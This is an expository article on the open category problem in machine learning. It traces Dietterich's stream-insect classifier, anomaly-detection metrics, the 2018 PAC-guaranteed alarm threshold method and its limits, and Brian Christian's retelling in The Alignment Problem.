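# The open category problem: classifiers that must label inputs from classes they never saw

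## The insect survey and the case for robust AI, to 2017

A classifier is a program trained to give each input one label from a fixed list. The open category problem is that it gives one of those labels even to inputs that belong to none of the listed classes. Computer vision researchers mostly call the task of solving this problem open set recognition. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, encountered the problem while building a system to identify stream insects, and later used it as a leading example in arguing that artificial intelligence was not yet robust enough for dangerous work. Brian Christian retold the insect story for general readers in *The Alignment Problem* (2020).

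### Counting insects in streams

Biologists count the insects in a stream because the mix of species reflects which pollutants have been in the water. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) describes an annual randomized survey of stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies run by the United States Environmental Protection Agency. Field workers collect specimens with a kicknet, and someone in a laboratory then identifies each insect at least to genus. Collecting a sample takes minutes, but identifying the insects can take days, and few people are trained to do it.

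The Oregon State project, BugID, set out to automate the slow part. Its apparatus pumped each specimen through a tube of alcohol to a microscope, where a jet of liquid rotated the insect until its back faced the camera. In *Automated processing and identification of benthic invertebrate samples*, Lytle, Martínez-Muñoz and colleagues (2010) reported that the system correctly identified 94.5% of images in a small task with nine kinds of stonefly. Two of the nine look much alike. The system correctly identified more than 90% of the images of each, while 26 graduate students and faculty who had studied 50 labelled pictures of the pair told them apart only 78.6% of the time.

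The group then moved to 54 taxa (species, genera or similar groupings), which covered most of the stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies of the Pacific Northwest. Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, gives round figures of 100 specimens per taxon and about 90% accuracy for this version. Those figures are somewhat high, since the image collection held 3,394 specimens, or about 63 per taxon, and accuracy in 2011 was 74.3% on all 54 taxa and 88% on a subset of 29.

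The test images came only from taxa in the training data, but real kicknet samples also contain leaves, twigs, small rocks, trash, worms, and other kinds of insects. By Dietterich's count, there are about 76,000 species of freshwater insect worldwide, including 1,200 in the United States. A known class is one with labelled examples in the training data, and researchers also call inputs from known classes nominal. An alien is an input whose true class was absent from the training data. For the BugID classifier, a twig was an alien, and so was a mayfly from a genus missing from its training images.

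Having a technician remove the alien specimens first would leave the technician doing most of the job the system was supposed to take over, because they would have to identify the specimens well enough to know which ones to remove.

### Why every alien receives a label

BugID, like most classifiers, was trained discriminatively, which means it learned only the boundaries between the known classes. The alternative, generative training, builds a model of what each class looks like. Discriminative training is the standard choice because it usually gives higher accuracy. But if every possible image is a point in a space, discriminative training on 54 taxa divides the whole space into 54 regions, including the enormous parts where no training image fell. A picture of a leaf therefore lies in one of these regions and is given an insect's name. The classifier mislabels every alien in this way because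 no region stands for "none of these".

A discriminative classifier estimates P(y|x), the probability of class y given input x, on the assumption that one of the listed classes is correct. Detecting aliens requires P(x), how likely such an input is at all, or P(x|y), how likely it is within each class. Suppose that three classes are equally common and that a strange image has a probability of 10⁻¹² under the first and 10⁻¹⁴ under each of the others. The image is very improbable under all three classes, but Bayes' rule divides each figure by their sum, so the first class gets a probability of 98%.

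Neural networks make the same loss of information easy to see. (BugID used votes from decision trees, but the logic carries over.) The last layer of a network computes a raw score for each class, the logit, written ℓ. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

p(class k) = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

If a classifier gives three classes the logits (5, 0, 0), the first class gets a probability of 148.4/150.4, or 98.7%, since exp(5) is about 148.4 and exp(0) is 1. With logits (10, 5, 5), every exponential is larger by a factor of exp(5), which cancels between numerator and denominator, so the first class again gets 98.7%. The second input produced much higher scores for all three classes, but the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. They show how far the first class is ahead of the others, but not how much evidence there was in total.

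Choosing features only to separate known classes can also discard information needed to detect new ones. The insect project at first used black-and-white images because tests had shown that color was not needed to tell the known taxa apart. Dietterich (2017) reports in *Robust Artificial Intelligence* that color turned out to be very useful for detecting new taxa, and concludes that an anomaly detector should get every available feature.

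### How to measure detection

The obvious fix is to let the system reject some inputs. It computes an anomaly score, which measures how unlike the training data an input looks, and rejects the input as alien if the score is above an alarm threshold. Even a classifier's lack of confidence can serve as the score. Lowering the threshold raises both the alien detection rate, or recall, which is the share of aliens the system rejects, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of known-class inputs it wrongly rejects.

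Two further measures let researchers compare methods without first agreeing on a threshold. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of aliens missed equals the share of known-class inputs wrongly flagged as alien. The AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots detection rate against false alarm rate. It equals the probability that a random alien scores as more anomalous than a random known-class input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

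In a toy example, three aliens score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three known-class inputs score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. An alarm threshold of 0.5 misses one of the three aliens and wrongly flags one of the three known inputs. Both error rates are one third, so the equal error rate is 33%. The alien has the higher score in seven of the nine possible pairs of an alien and a known input, so the AUROC is 0.78.

The right measure depends on the use. For safety work, Dietterich (2021), in the anomaly-detection lecture of *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, recommends the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of aliens. This fixes the rate of missed aliens, the dangerous error, at 5% and then measures how many false alarms result.

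### Why low confidence was a poor alarm

When Dietterich's group tried rejecting low-confidence predictions, the equal error rate was more than 20%, meaning that the system rejected more than a fifth of the insects it had learned and gave more than a fifth of the novel objects the name of a known insect. There had been some reason to expect better. An object from an unknown class does not closely resemble any known class, so it might fall near the boundaries between them, where the classifier is least certain. Dietterich reported in his address that this is sometimes true of the insects.

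If a sample of 1,000 objects contains 200 aliens, at a 20% equal error rate 160 aliens and 160 good specimens go back to the expert. The other 40 aliens enter the count and make up 6% of it. If half of the sample is alien, aliens make up 20% of the count.

The origin of the 20% figure is a little unclear. The address gives it without describing the test, and the 2024 talk calls it a "simple estimate" from 2011 for the 54 classes. The group had published a detailed insect test with nearly the same result (equal error rates of 20.6%, 20.1% and 23.2% on three splits of the data) but a different design. In that test, Lytle and colleagues set nine stonefly taxa against ten taxa that the system had never seen. Instead of the classifier's confidence, they used a separate model of familiarity, built on image features that the nine stoneflies shared, whereas the classifier used features that told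 them apart. The 20% figure is therefore weak evidence against confidence in particular. If anything, the similar results suggest that a bad choice of score was not the whole problem, since a model made for the purpose did about as badly.

In the same test, a stricter threshold removed 89.8% of the unfamiliar specimens but also rejected 38.9% of the stoneflies. At the equal error rate, 71% of the unfamiliar specimens that got through were assigned to just three of the nine taxa. Because the survey's whole output is a tally by taxon, such errors do not average out and can be mistaken for a healthy population. Lytle and colleagues also suggested that the trade-off would improve if unfamiliar taxa were rarer in the samples. That would reduce contamination of the count, but the detection and false alarm rates are shares within each group, so changing the mix should not affect them.

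Better evidence against relying on the classifier came from experiments with conformal prediction, a method with a statistical guarantee. A conformal predictor outputs a set of labels, and promises that the set contains the true one with probability 1 − ε, where the user picks ε. Fern, Dietterich and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Behavior in Open Worlds*, lay out the usual recipe:

1. Hold back part of the training data for validation.
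2. For each class, compute how badly each validation example fits its own label, and find the value that a share 1 − ε of them stay below.
3. For a new input, output every label whose misfit is no greater than that class's value.

The correct output for an alien is the empty set, because every known label is wrong. The guarantee covers only inputs that resemble the training data, so it does not apply to aliens, whose true class could not be in any set of known labels.

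The group measured the results by what it called ambiguity, which is the number of labels in the output minus one, divided by the number of known classes minus one. A single label gives 0. With four known classes, all four labels give 1 and the empty set gives −1/3. One experiment trained AlexNet, an early deep image network, on cats, dogs, fictional animals and string beans, then showed it mushrooms. Other experiments trained random forests, which are large collections of randomized decision trees, with some classes held out. On handwritten digits, the forests' ambiguity on the held-out classes fell below zero, so the method returned some empty sets, but it stayed far from the ideal. Fern and colleagues concluded that standard conformal prediction cannot reliably detect unknown classes.

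More troublingly, as the random forests received more training examples, they became very confident that inputs from novel classes belonged to known ones. The group's progress report on this work appears in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (Kumar, 2016), a page of the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that funded it. The group saw a similar effect when a deep network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, was tested on character graphics from the video game NetHack. A likely reason is that more data makes the trees agree more closely on where the class boundaries run, and those boundaries extend through regions with no data. Most machine learning errors shrink as the training set grows, but this one got worse, at least in these experiments, so adding more data would not fix it unless that data included the missing classes.

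Later results on insects are more favorable to confidence scores. *Open-Set Recognition of Novel Species in Biodiversity Monitoring* (2025) compared 37 methods on insects from three regions and found that plain softmax scores remain a strong baseline. This finding only ranks them against other methods, and they can still miss many new species. *AquaMonitor* (2025), a collection of 2.7 million images from two years of monitoring aquatic invertebrates, still lists open set recognition among the challenges of real deployment.

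### The address to the AAAI

Dietterich used the insect story to make a broader point in his February 2016 presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. The address was printed in the fall of 2017. He began by observing that rapid progress in vision, speech and game playing was encouraging people to use AI where mistakes have serious consequences, as in self-driving cars, robotic surgery, automated stock trading, control of the power grid, and autonomous weapons. He held that the technology was not robust enough for any of these uses, and he favored a treaty banning autonomous weapons.

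Robustness here includes resistance to cyberattack, user error and badly specified goals, but Dietterich sets these aside in the address to concentrate on what a system's model of the world gets wrong or leaves out. Known unknowns are uncertainties that the model represents, such as which of several listed diseases a patient has, while unknown unknowns are things missing from the model, such as an unlisted disease. By his account, AI research spent its first decades on fully known worlds like chess, turned to known unknowns around 1980 as probabilistic methods spread, and now had to deal with unknown unknowns.

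Dietterich first argues that nobody can build a complete model, because of two old problems from AI research. The qualification problem is that one cannot list every precondition of an action. A car will start only if it has fuel, a charged battery, no potato in the tailpipe, and so on without end. The ramification problem is that one cannot list every consequence of an action either.

The second answer is that a complete model would be undesirable even if it were possible, because of what it would cost in data. Dietterich summarizes learning theory in a rough formula:

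error rate ∝ model complexity / training data size

A model of everything would be so complex that it would need an extremely large training set to reach a tolerable error rate. When data are limited, designers have to oversimplify the model on purpose. Every AI system will therefore have to act without a complete and correct model of the world, and it needs some way to cope when its model fails.

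The first answer has held up better than the second. The formula was only a rule of thumb, and very large networks trained on very large data sets have since changed what is practical. In a 2024 talk, Dietterich shows today's broadly trained foundation models as representing nearly everything their designers know about. That still leaves out whatever the designers do not know about, which included the potato.

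The address uses open category classification as perhaps the best illustration of model failure. The guarantees of learning theory hold only when test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. Some violations of that condition can be corrected. If only the frequency of different inputs changes, while the relation between inputs and labels stays fixed, established methods can adjust for it. A new class is a more serious violation because the correct answer is not among the possible outputs. It is also hard to detect in time. A system that can wait may compare its latest batch of inputs with an earlier one and detect a shift, but a self-driving car must classify the single object in front of it.

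Miscounting the insects in a stream does not kill anyone, and the address gives no case of an alien input causing harm in any of its five high-stakes uses. It argues by analogy from insects to cars and weapons. The analogy is reasonable because discriminative training works the same way whatever the images show, but how often alien inputs occur and how much harm they do must be established separately for each use.

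### What was already known

Letting a classifier decline to answer was an old idea by 2016. C. K. Chow had worked out the optimal rule in 1970. As Dietterich (2021) states it in the rejection lecture of *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, a classifier should reject an input whenever the probability of the most likely class is below 1 − ε, where ε is the error rate the user will accept. The rule is optimal when the probabilities are the true ones, which requires the list of classes to be complete. It deals well with an insect that could be either of two known species, but with ε at 5%, it would accept the softmax example above, at 98.7%, whether the input was a stonefly or a twig. Dietterich's later course at Oregon State University, *Trustable Machine Learning*, also treats the reject option as a method for a closed world and covers open category detection in a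 separate lecture.

Earlier work had also addressed the open version of the problem. In 2013 Walter Scheirer and colleagues formally defined open set recognition, with a penalty for classifiers that assign known classes to regions far from any training example. The address cites that work and several successors, including a 2014 method by Qing Da, Yang Yu and Zhi-Hua Zhou that learns about new classes from unlabelled data. In 2010 Lytle and colleagues had named rejecting novel species as a requirement for automated surveys. Eric Horvitz had also devoted the 2008 AAAI presidential address to artificial intelligence in the open world.

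Researchers knew about both the failure and the need to reject unfamiliar inputs before Dietterich's address. The address presented this image-recognition problem as a test case for safety. If a system cannot tell that a twig is not an insect, there is little reason to trust it to notice something new on a road or a battlefield. That framing also raised the standard for a solution. A better average benchmark score might satisfy computer vision researchers, but someone fielding a surgical robot would want to know in advance how many inputs from unknown classes it will miss. Fern and colleagues therefore aimed for a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, meaning that, given enough data, the error stays below a stated bound with a stated probability. The address itself described only an anomaly detector placed in front of the classifier and tested on letters of the alphabet, with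 no guarantee of how many inputs from unknown classes it would catch.

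## Alarm thresholds and the guarantee of 2018

### Screening inputs before classification

In the design from the AAAI address, the classifier labels only the inputs that an anomaly detector has let through. Dietterich reported a test of this design on a standard data set of printed letters. The group trained the detector on only the letters A and B, then tested it on all 26 letters, with C to Z as the aliens. It separated the aliens from the As and Bs better than conformal prediction did. But to miss fewer than 5% of the aliens, the system had to reject 50% of the As and Bs.

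The group could measure that trade-off only because it knew which letters were alien. Outside an experiment, a designer usually has no labelled aliens. The designer can still set the false alarm rate using examples from known classes. To reject 10% of them, the designer puts the threshold at the score that 10% of them exceed. But safety depends on how many aliens score below that threshold and go undetected, which can't be estimated from known-class examples alone.

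### Inferring the aliens' scores from a mixed sample

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, found a way to set the threshold for a chosen alien detection rate without any labelled aliens. Dietterich and Fern were among the authors. The method needs a clean sample, which contains only known classes, and an unlabelled mixture sample, in which a fraction α of the inputs are aliens. For the insect survey, the clean sample would be the labelled training images and the mixture would be unsorted material from the kicknet. The user must also supply α. The procedure is then:

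1. Train an anomaly detector on the clean sample.
2. Compute anomaly scores for both samples.
3. At each possible threshold, find the share of each sample that scores at or below it.
4. From these two shares and α, work out the share of aliens that score at or below it.
5. Choose the highest threshold at which that share is no more than q, the miss rate the user will accept.

Most of the experiments used an isolation forest as the detector. It builds many trees, each of which splits the data on randomly chosen features at randomly chosen values until every point is isolated. Unusual points are isolated after fewer splits, so a short average path through the trees gives a high anomaly score. Liu and colleagues grew 1,000 trees, each on a random 20% of the clean sample. They scored each clean point using only trees that had not trained on it, because including the others would have given clean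 points lower anomaly scores than new inputs from the same classes.

Step 4 is simple algebra. Let F₀, Fₐ and Fₘ be the shares of known-class inputs, aliens and mixture inputs that score at or below some value. The mixture consists of known-class inputs and aliens in the proportions 1 − α and α, so

Fₘ = (1 − α)F₀ + αFₐ

and therefore

Fₐ = (Fₘ − (1 − α)F₀) / α

Suppose that a mixture of 1,000 inputs contains 100 aliens, so α = 0.1, and that at some score, F₀ = 0.90 and Fₘ = 0.815. Then 815 inputs in the mixture score at or below that score. Of the 900 known-class inputs, 90%, or 810, should be among them. The other five must be aliens, so Fₐ = 5/100 = 0.05. A threshold at this score catches 95% of the aliens and wrongly rejects 10% of the known-class inputs, although nobody has identified any of the aliens.

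Dividing by α makes the estimate of Fₐ sensitive to small errors in Fₘ. If chance raises Fₘ by 0.01, to 0.825, the estimate rises by 0.1, to 0.15. The estimate is also sensitive to errors in α. A user who assumed α = 0.2 would get (0.815 − 0.72)/0.2 = 0.475, conclude that the threshold misses almost half the aliens, and lower it, which would produce more false alarms.

Sampling noise can make the estimated share negative, or make it fall as the score rises. Liu and colleagues tried smoothing the curve to remove these impossible values, but this did not help overall. In one synthetic test with α = 0.1 and 1,000 inputs per sample, smoothing raised the average detection rate from 93.4% to 96.9% but also raised the false alarm rate from 1.7% to 31.3%.

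### The guarantee

Theorem 1 gives the amount of data that makes the estimate trustworthy. Let ε be an extra allowance for misses caused by finite samples, and δ the accepted chance that the promise fails. If each sample contains n inputs, drawn independently, and

n > ½ · ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − α)/α)²

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen threshold catches at least a share 1 − (q + ε) of the aliens. The paper writes η for q + ε. Its text calls η the target detection rate, but in the theorem it is the permitted miss rate.

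With q, ε and δ all set to 0.05, the method is guaranteed, with 95% confidence, to detect at least 90% of aliens. This requires about 7,900 inputs per sample if half of the mixture is alien, 315,000 if a tenth is, and 34.6 million if a hundredth is. Setting q and ε to 0.025 each raises the guaranteed detection rate to 95% but quadruples the required sample sizes.

The proof uses a 1990 result by Pascal Massart. When a curve such as F₀ is estimated from n points, the chance that the estimate is off by more than t at even one score is at most 2exp(−2nt²). The error in Fₐ is at most 1/α times the error in Fₘ plus (1 − α)/α times the error in F₀. If neither error exceeds εα/(2 − α), the total is at most ε. For α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, both estimates must be accurate to within 0.0026. With n set by the formula, each estimate is accurate enough with probability √(1 − δ), and since the samples are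 independent, both are with probability 1 − δ. The estimated miss rate at the chosen threshold is at most q, so the true rate is then at most q + ε.

The formula does not include the anomaly detector's quality. The guarantee would hold even for random scores, but a threshold that caught 95% of aliens would then also reject 95% of known-class inputs. A bad detector causes more false alarms, and the theorem does not limit them.

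A corollary extends the guarantee to users who know only an upper bound α′ on the alien fraction α. They can use α′ in place of α, provided that known-class inputs are at least as likely as mixture inputs to score below any given value. Most reasonable detectors meet this condition. A looser bound reduces the amount of data required, but in the extreme case of α′ = 1, the algorithm treats the whole mixture as alien and rejects 95% of it, which meets the guarantee but makes the detector useless in practice.

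### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues first used synthetic data, which let them generate as many aliens as they needed. Known-class points had nine coordinates drawn from a standard normal distribution, and in each alien three or four randomly chosen coordinates had a mean of 3 instead of 0. They varied the sample size from 100 to 10,000 inputs and α from 0.01 to 0.5, repeated each setting 100 times, and set a target detection rate of 95%.

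With α = 0.01 and 100 inputs, the mixture held one alien on average, and the method caught only 71% of the aliens in the test data. With 10,000 inputs, it caught 91.8% at the same α and 95.1% at α = 0.1. At α = 0.5, it reached the target with 100 inputs, and with 10,000 its false alarm rate was 1.4%, the same as for a threshold set with full knowledge of the aliens.

The theorem requires much more data than the method needed in these experiments. For each setting, Liu and colleagues computed the sample size that the theorem would require for the detection rate that 95 of the 100 runs achieved. It was between 38 and about 2,900 times the actual size. One likely reason is that the proof bounds the error at every score and for every possible pair of distributions, although only the error near the threshold matters. The formula is more useful for estimating how data needs grow (aliens that are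 ten times rarer require about a hundred times more data) than for choosing a sample size.

The real-data experiments used six data sets from the University of California, Irvine (UCI) and two image collections, each with its classes divided into known and alien. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the known classes were 1, 3 and 7. For Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, 200 classes were known and 800 were alien. The anomaly score for Tiny ImageNet came from the confidence of a deep network instead of an isolation forest. The method set its threshold on nine tenths of the mixture and labelled the remaining tenth, repeating this until every tenth had been labelled.

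The same group and a sixth author, Debashis Mondal, repeated these experiments in a journal version, *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022). The table gives both versions' results when a fifth of the mixture is alien and the target detection rate is 95%.

| Data set | Aliens caught, 2018 | False alarms, 2018 | Aliens caught, 2022 | False alarms, 2022 |
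|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 91.5% | 16.2% | 92.8% | 25.9% |
| Digits (UCI) | 92.0% | 13.9% | 93.4% | 22.6% |
| Page layout blocks | 94.6% | 20.7% | 93.5% | 18.6% |
| Landsat (satellite images) | 94.5% | 7.4% | 92.6% | 40.7% |
| Shuttle (spacecraft sensors) | 94.9% | 6.3% | 95.1% | 0.1% |
| Covertype (forest types) | 95.0% | 0.3% | 94.0% | 83.2% |
| MNIST | 96.6% | 36.1% | 94.6% | 32.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 94.2% | 66.7% | 93.7% | 66.5% |

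Detection rates were close to the target in both versions, and fell short mainly where the samples were small. False alarm rates varied enormously, from 3.6% to 26.9% on the UCI sets according to the text of the 2018 paper, although its appendix shows Covertype below 1%. The journal version gives a range of 0.06% to 85.05%, with Covertype the worst. The 2018 paper does not list which forest types counted as known, so the reason for the reversal is unclear. The journal version also reports that the isolation forest was the weak part, because scores from a classifier trained to tell the clean sample from the mixture worked much better on Covertype.

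A user of the method can thus expect to catch roughly the guaranteed share of aliens, but cannot tell beforehand whether it will falsely flag one known-class input in a thousand or most of them. The journal version adds a corollary that bounds the false alarm rate once the user has chosen a threshold. The true rate exceeds the rate in the clean sample by at most √(ln(4/δ)/(2n)), though the samples must be slightly larger for both guarantees to hold together. With 10,000 inputs per sample and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.5 percentage points.

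### How accurately α must be known

Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of overestimating α by 0.002 to 0.01. In the 2018 experiments, this raised the detection rate by 1 to 5 percentage points and the false alarm rate by up to 33.6 points. In the 2022 experiments, the largest increase in the false alarm rate was 24.6 points. On Shuttle, for example, using 0.108 when the true α was 0.1 raised the false alarm rate from 0.2% to 17.4%.

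The identity explains why such a small error has such a large effect. If a mixture of 1,000 inputs contains 100 aliens, a user who assumes α = 0.108 expects 108. The extra eight are known-class inputs with ordinary scores. They make up 7.4% of the supposed aliens, which is more than the 5% that the algorithm may miss, so the threshold has to drop into the middle of the known-class scores to catch some of them.

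With unlimited data, even a detector that ranked every alien above every known-class input would have a false alarm rate of 1 − qα′/(α′ − α) once α′ − α exceeds qα′. At q = 0.05, false alarms begin when α′ is about 5% above the true value, or 0.105 for a true α of 0.1. At α′ = 0.2, the same detector would reject 90% of known-class inputs. The corollary on upper bounds is correct, but it is useful in practice only if the bound is very tight.

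Liu and colleagues suggested that users could get a bound on α from domain knowledge, earlier data or inspection of a sample. Inspection can still lead to many false alarms. If an expert identifies 300 specimens and finds 30 aliens, the 95% upper confidence limit on α is about 0.13. With α set to that value, even a perfect detector would reject roughly four fifths of the known insects.

The expert's labels are more useful for setting the threshold directly. Suppose the expert keeps labelling until 59 randomly drawn aliens have been found, then sets the threshold just below their lowest score. The chance that all 59 score above the lowest 5% of aliens is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, so with 95% confidence this threshold catches at least 95% of aliens. At α = 0.1 the expert would need to identify about 590 specimens, whereas the 2018 theorem requires about 1.26 million unlabelled inputs per sample for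 the same guarantee. Using the lowest score may cause many false alarms, but it doesn't require knowing α. The 2018 method makes most sense when labels are very expensive, unlabelled data are plentiful and the user has an independent source for α.

### Estimating α from the data

The 2018 paper named a method for computing a tight upper bound on α as an important open problem, and its authors believed such a method was possible. By 2022 they had concluded that it was impossible, at least without further assumptions. Aliens that look exactly like known-class inputs cannot be detected in the mixture. If a fifth of the aliens are like this, a mixture with α = 0.1 is indistinguishable from one with α = 0.08 that contains only the other kind. The journal version cites a 2010 proof by Gilles Blanchard, Gyemin Lee and Clayton Scott that, under a mild condition on the known-class data, no method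 can give a useful upper confidence bound that holds for all distributions.

The same obstacle appears in positive-unlabelled learning, where a program has examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture of that class with others. *DEDPUL* (2019) notes that the data identify only the largest share of the mixture that the labelled class could make up. In alien detection, this gives the smallest possible α, but the guarantee needs an upper bound on α. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021) derives finite-sample guarantees for estimates of the share itself, but only under conditions on a classifier trained to separate the labelled examples from the mixture.

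Most practical methods therefore estimate the smallest α consistent with the data. Lin and Long (2018), in *A Flexible Procedure for Mixture Proportion Estimation in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, trained a classifier to tell the two samples apart and estimated the share from its output probabilities. They proved that two such estimators converge to the right answer as the data grow. The journal version compared nine estimators, including four from Lin and Long's comparison and a new one that tries increasing values of α until the mismatch between the data and a valid curve for the aliens is no larger than resampling would produce by chance.

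On synthetic data, the estimates from eight of the nine estimators moved toward the true α as the samples grew. Liu and colleagues then used five of the estimators to set thresholds on the UCI data. On the larger data sets, four of them gave detection and false alarm rates that approached those obtained with the true α. The fifth consistently overestimated α and caused many false alarms.

They advise computing three estimates, using the new method if they agree, and otherwise using one based on the slope of the classifier's ROC curve. That fallback tended to underestimate α in the synthetic tests. An underestimate sets the threshold too high and lets aliens through, so the fallback is a questionable choice for safety work. If the aliens include the undetectable fifth described above, then with an estimate of 0.08 and an assumed 10% false alarm rate, the method would catch 95% of the distinctive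 aliens but only about 78% of all aliens. The estimators make the method usable without outside knowledge of α, but the guarantee no longer holds.

The journal version also works out how to divide a fixed number of inputs between the two samples. When aliens are rare, nearly equal samples are best. With δ split evenly between the two curves, the mixture should get 52% of the inputs at α = 0.1 and 82% at α = 0.9, where the mixture is mostly aliens.

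### The other assumptions

The theorem also assumes that future aliens come from the same distribution as those in the mixture. Aliens can become more or less frequent, since the threshold depends only on how they score, but they must be of the same kinds. Liu and colleagues consider this reasonable for the insect survey, and it is for repeated samples from similar streams. But if the threshold was set on twigs and worms, the guarantee does not cover a newly arrived species of mayfly, which may look far more like the known insects. The assumption fails completely against an adversary, who can choose aliens that score low. Liu and colleagues accept this and say that such settings need a different kind of guarantee.

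Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies to aliens as a whole rather than to each alien class. If one species makes up 4% of the aliens and closely resembles a known one, the system can miss every specimen of it and still catch 95% of aliens overall. This may be tolerable in a count of stream insects, but in a self-driving car, the rare class that the system always misses may be the most important one to detect.

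The known classes must also appear in the same proportions in both samples. This is hard to achieve in the insect survey, because a training collection assembled taxon by taxon will not match the proportions in a stream. If a taxon with unusually high anomaly scores is more common in the stream than in the training data, the subtraction counts some of its members as aliens.

Later work has relaxed this last condition. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (2022) lets the proportions of the known classes change between the labelled and unlabelled samples. It aims to estimate the new proportions, including the share of one novel class, and to train a classifier that covers all the classes. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) studies the same setting. Both still require each known class to have the same distribution of inputs in the two samples, and both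 group everything new into a single extra class.

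## Brian Christian's account and the question of what to do after an alarm, 2018 to 2020

### Choosing a safe action

An alarm means that nobody should trust the classifier's answer, but the system still has to do something. In the insect survey, a technician can simply set the specimen aside for an expert to look at next week. A self-driving car may have only a few seconds to act. Dietterich discussed this problem in an interview on Kumar's page. The page is dated 2016, but the interview mentions the 2018 guarantee, so it must be later. He said designers should choose a safety action in advance. Whenever an anomaly score passed the alarm threshold, the system would take that action and ask a person for help.

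The right action depends on the machine, but as a general practice Dietterich recommended removing energy from the system. His example was Google's self-driving car, which had a backup that slowed the car and pulled it over if the computers lost power. He added that stopping is not always safe. If the unidentified object is a blanket of snow on an icy day, the car has to account for the slippery road and whether the cars behind can brake in time.

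The snow example shows a problem with any fixed response to an alarm. An anomaly score does not distinguish a newspaper blowing across the road, which a car should ignore, from a fallen motorcyclist. Choosing the right response requires knowledge of the situation, and an alarm means that the system lacks some of that knowledge. Dietterich offered no universal solution. He thought that people too often treat such cases as "ethical decision making", when the hard part is to describe correctly how the system should behave and then make sure that it does.

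Safe actions also have drawbacks, and when aliens are rare, most of these come from false alarms. A car that classifies 1,000 objects an hour with a false alarm rate of 1% would slow down needlessly ten times an hour. The 2018 guarantee does not limit that rate. Designers will be tempted to make the response weaker or slower, and Uber had done so before one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report found that the software kept changing its label for her among "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and ignored her earlier movements after each change. When it finally identified a hazard, it held back braking for one second, a delay that Uber had added out of concern about false alarms. The human operator was looking at a phone and got an audible alert about 0.2 seconds before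 impact. Although a person pushing a bicycle is not an exotic alien, the case shows that a label of "other" achieves little without a good response to it.

Dietterich's next plan was to extend alien detection from classifiers to agents, which choose a series of actions. Before acting, the agent would use a learned model of itself and its environment to search ahead through the states that might follow. If the search reached a state that the detector rated as alien, the agent would take its safety action and request help, because it would be about to enter a situation in which it was not competent to choose. According to the project summary, the agent would first rule out unsafe outcomes and only then maximize utility.

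This design makes false alarms more common because each decision involves many checks. If a search examines 50 states and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of searches will raise at least one. The design may also miss the aliens that matter most, because a model learned from familiar situations will mostly predict familiar situations. Dietterich (2021), in *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*, still covered prediction intervals for agents and the guarantee for alien detection in separate parts of the talk.

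Stopping safely does not prepare a car to handle the same situation next time, so in the 2024 talk Dietterich also discusses diagnosis and repair. If a new category caused the alarm, engineers can collect examples of it and retrain the classifier. They may need to add a sensor to deal with a new kind of visual obstruction, or add missing variables to the system's model to deal with a new hazard. Some failures raise no alarm. For example, a car may record that it kept the required two meters from a pedestrian when it did so only because the pedestrian jumped out of the way.

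### The insects in *The Alignment Problem*

Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) is a book for general readers about getting machine learning systems to do what people want. Christian discusses the insects around page 280, in the chapter "Uncertainty". The chapter opens with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a satellite warning system reported incoming American missiles. Petrov found the scale of the attack implausible and reported the warning as a false alarm. He was right, as sunlight had triggered it. Christian then discusses image classifiers that label random static with high confidence, followed by Dietterich's open category problem.

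Petrov's story shows why doubt is valuable, but not why a trained classifier lacks it. The static shows the overconfidence plainly, but few cameras will ever be pointed at static, so a skeptic could dismiss it as a laboratory trick. That objection doesn't apply to the insect story, because nobody was trying to fool BugID, and the leaves and twigs came in with ordinary samples. The story also shows a cause of the overconfidence: the classifier has to choose among predefined categories and has no "none of the above" option. SuperSummary's study guide, *The Alignment Problem*, locates this point on page 281.

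*The Alignment Problem, by Brian Christian*, an online summary, gives the number of insect species as 29, whereas Dietterich's address gives 54. The smaller figure probably refers to the project's subset of 29 taxa, which Oregon State University's *Insect Identification for Environmental Monitoring and Ecological Science* describes as the first part of the larger database. (The project also had 29 taxa of soil animals, but those did not come from streams.)

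A classifier learns each class from examples, which limits the obvious fix of adding "none of the above" as one more class. Dietterich's objection in the interview was that "we can't have labeled training data for all of the aliens". A class trained on leaves and twigs should catch those, but the classifier would probably still give a mayfly from an unlisted genus the name of a known one. Christian turns instead to methods that measure a network's uncertainty.

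### Dropout and robots that slow down

The main method in this part of the chapter is dropout, which began as a way to train networks. At each training step, the program switches off a random part of the network, which forces the rest to work without it. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2016), Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving dropout on after training. The user runs the same image through the network many times, with different parts switched off each time, and measures how much the answers vary.

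The name refers to Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single number. Calculating exactly with these distributions is impractical in large networks, but dropout can approximate the result with little computation. In *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Christian agrees with a simple account of dropout, in which an answer deserves more confidence if it stays the same whichever tenth of the network is missing, and less if it changes. He then brings up Uber's self-driving car.

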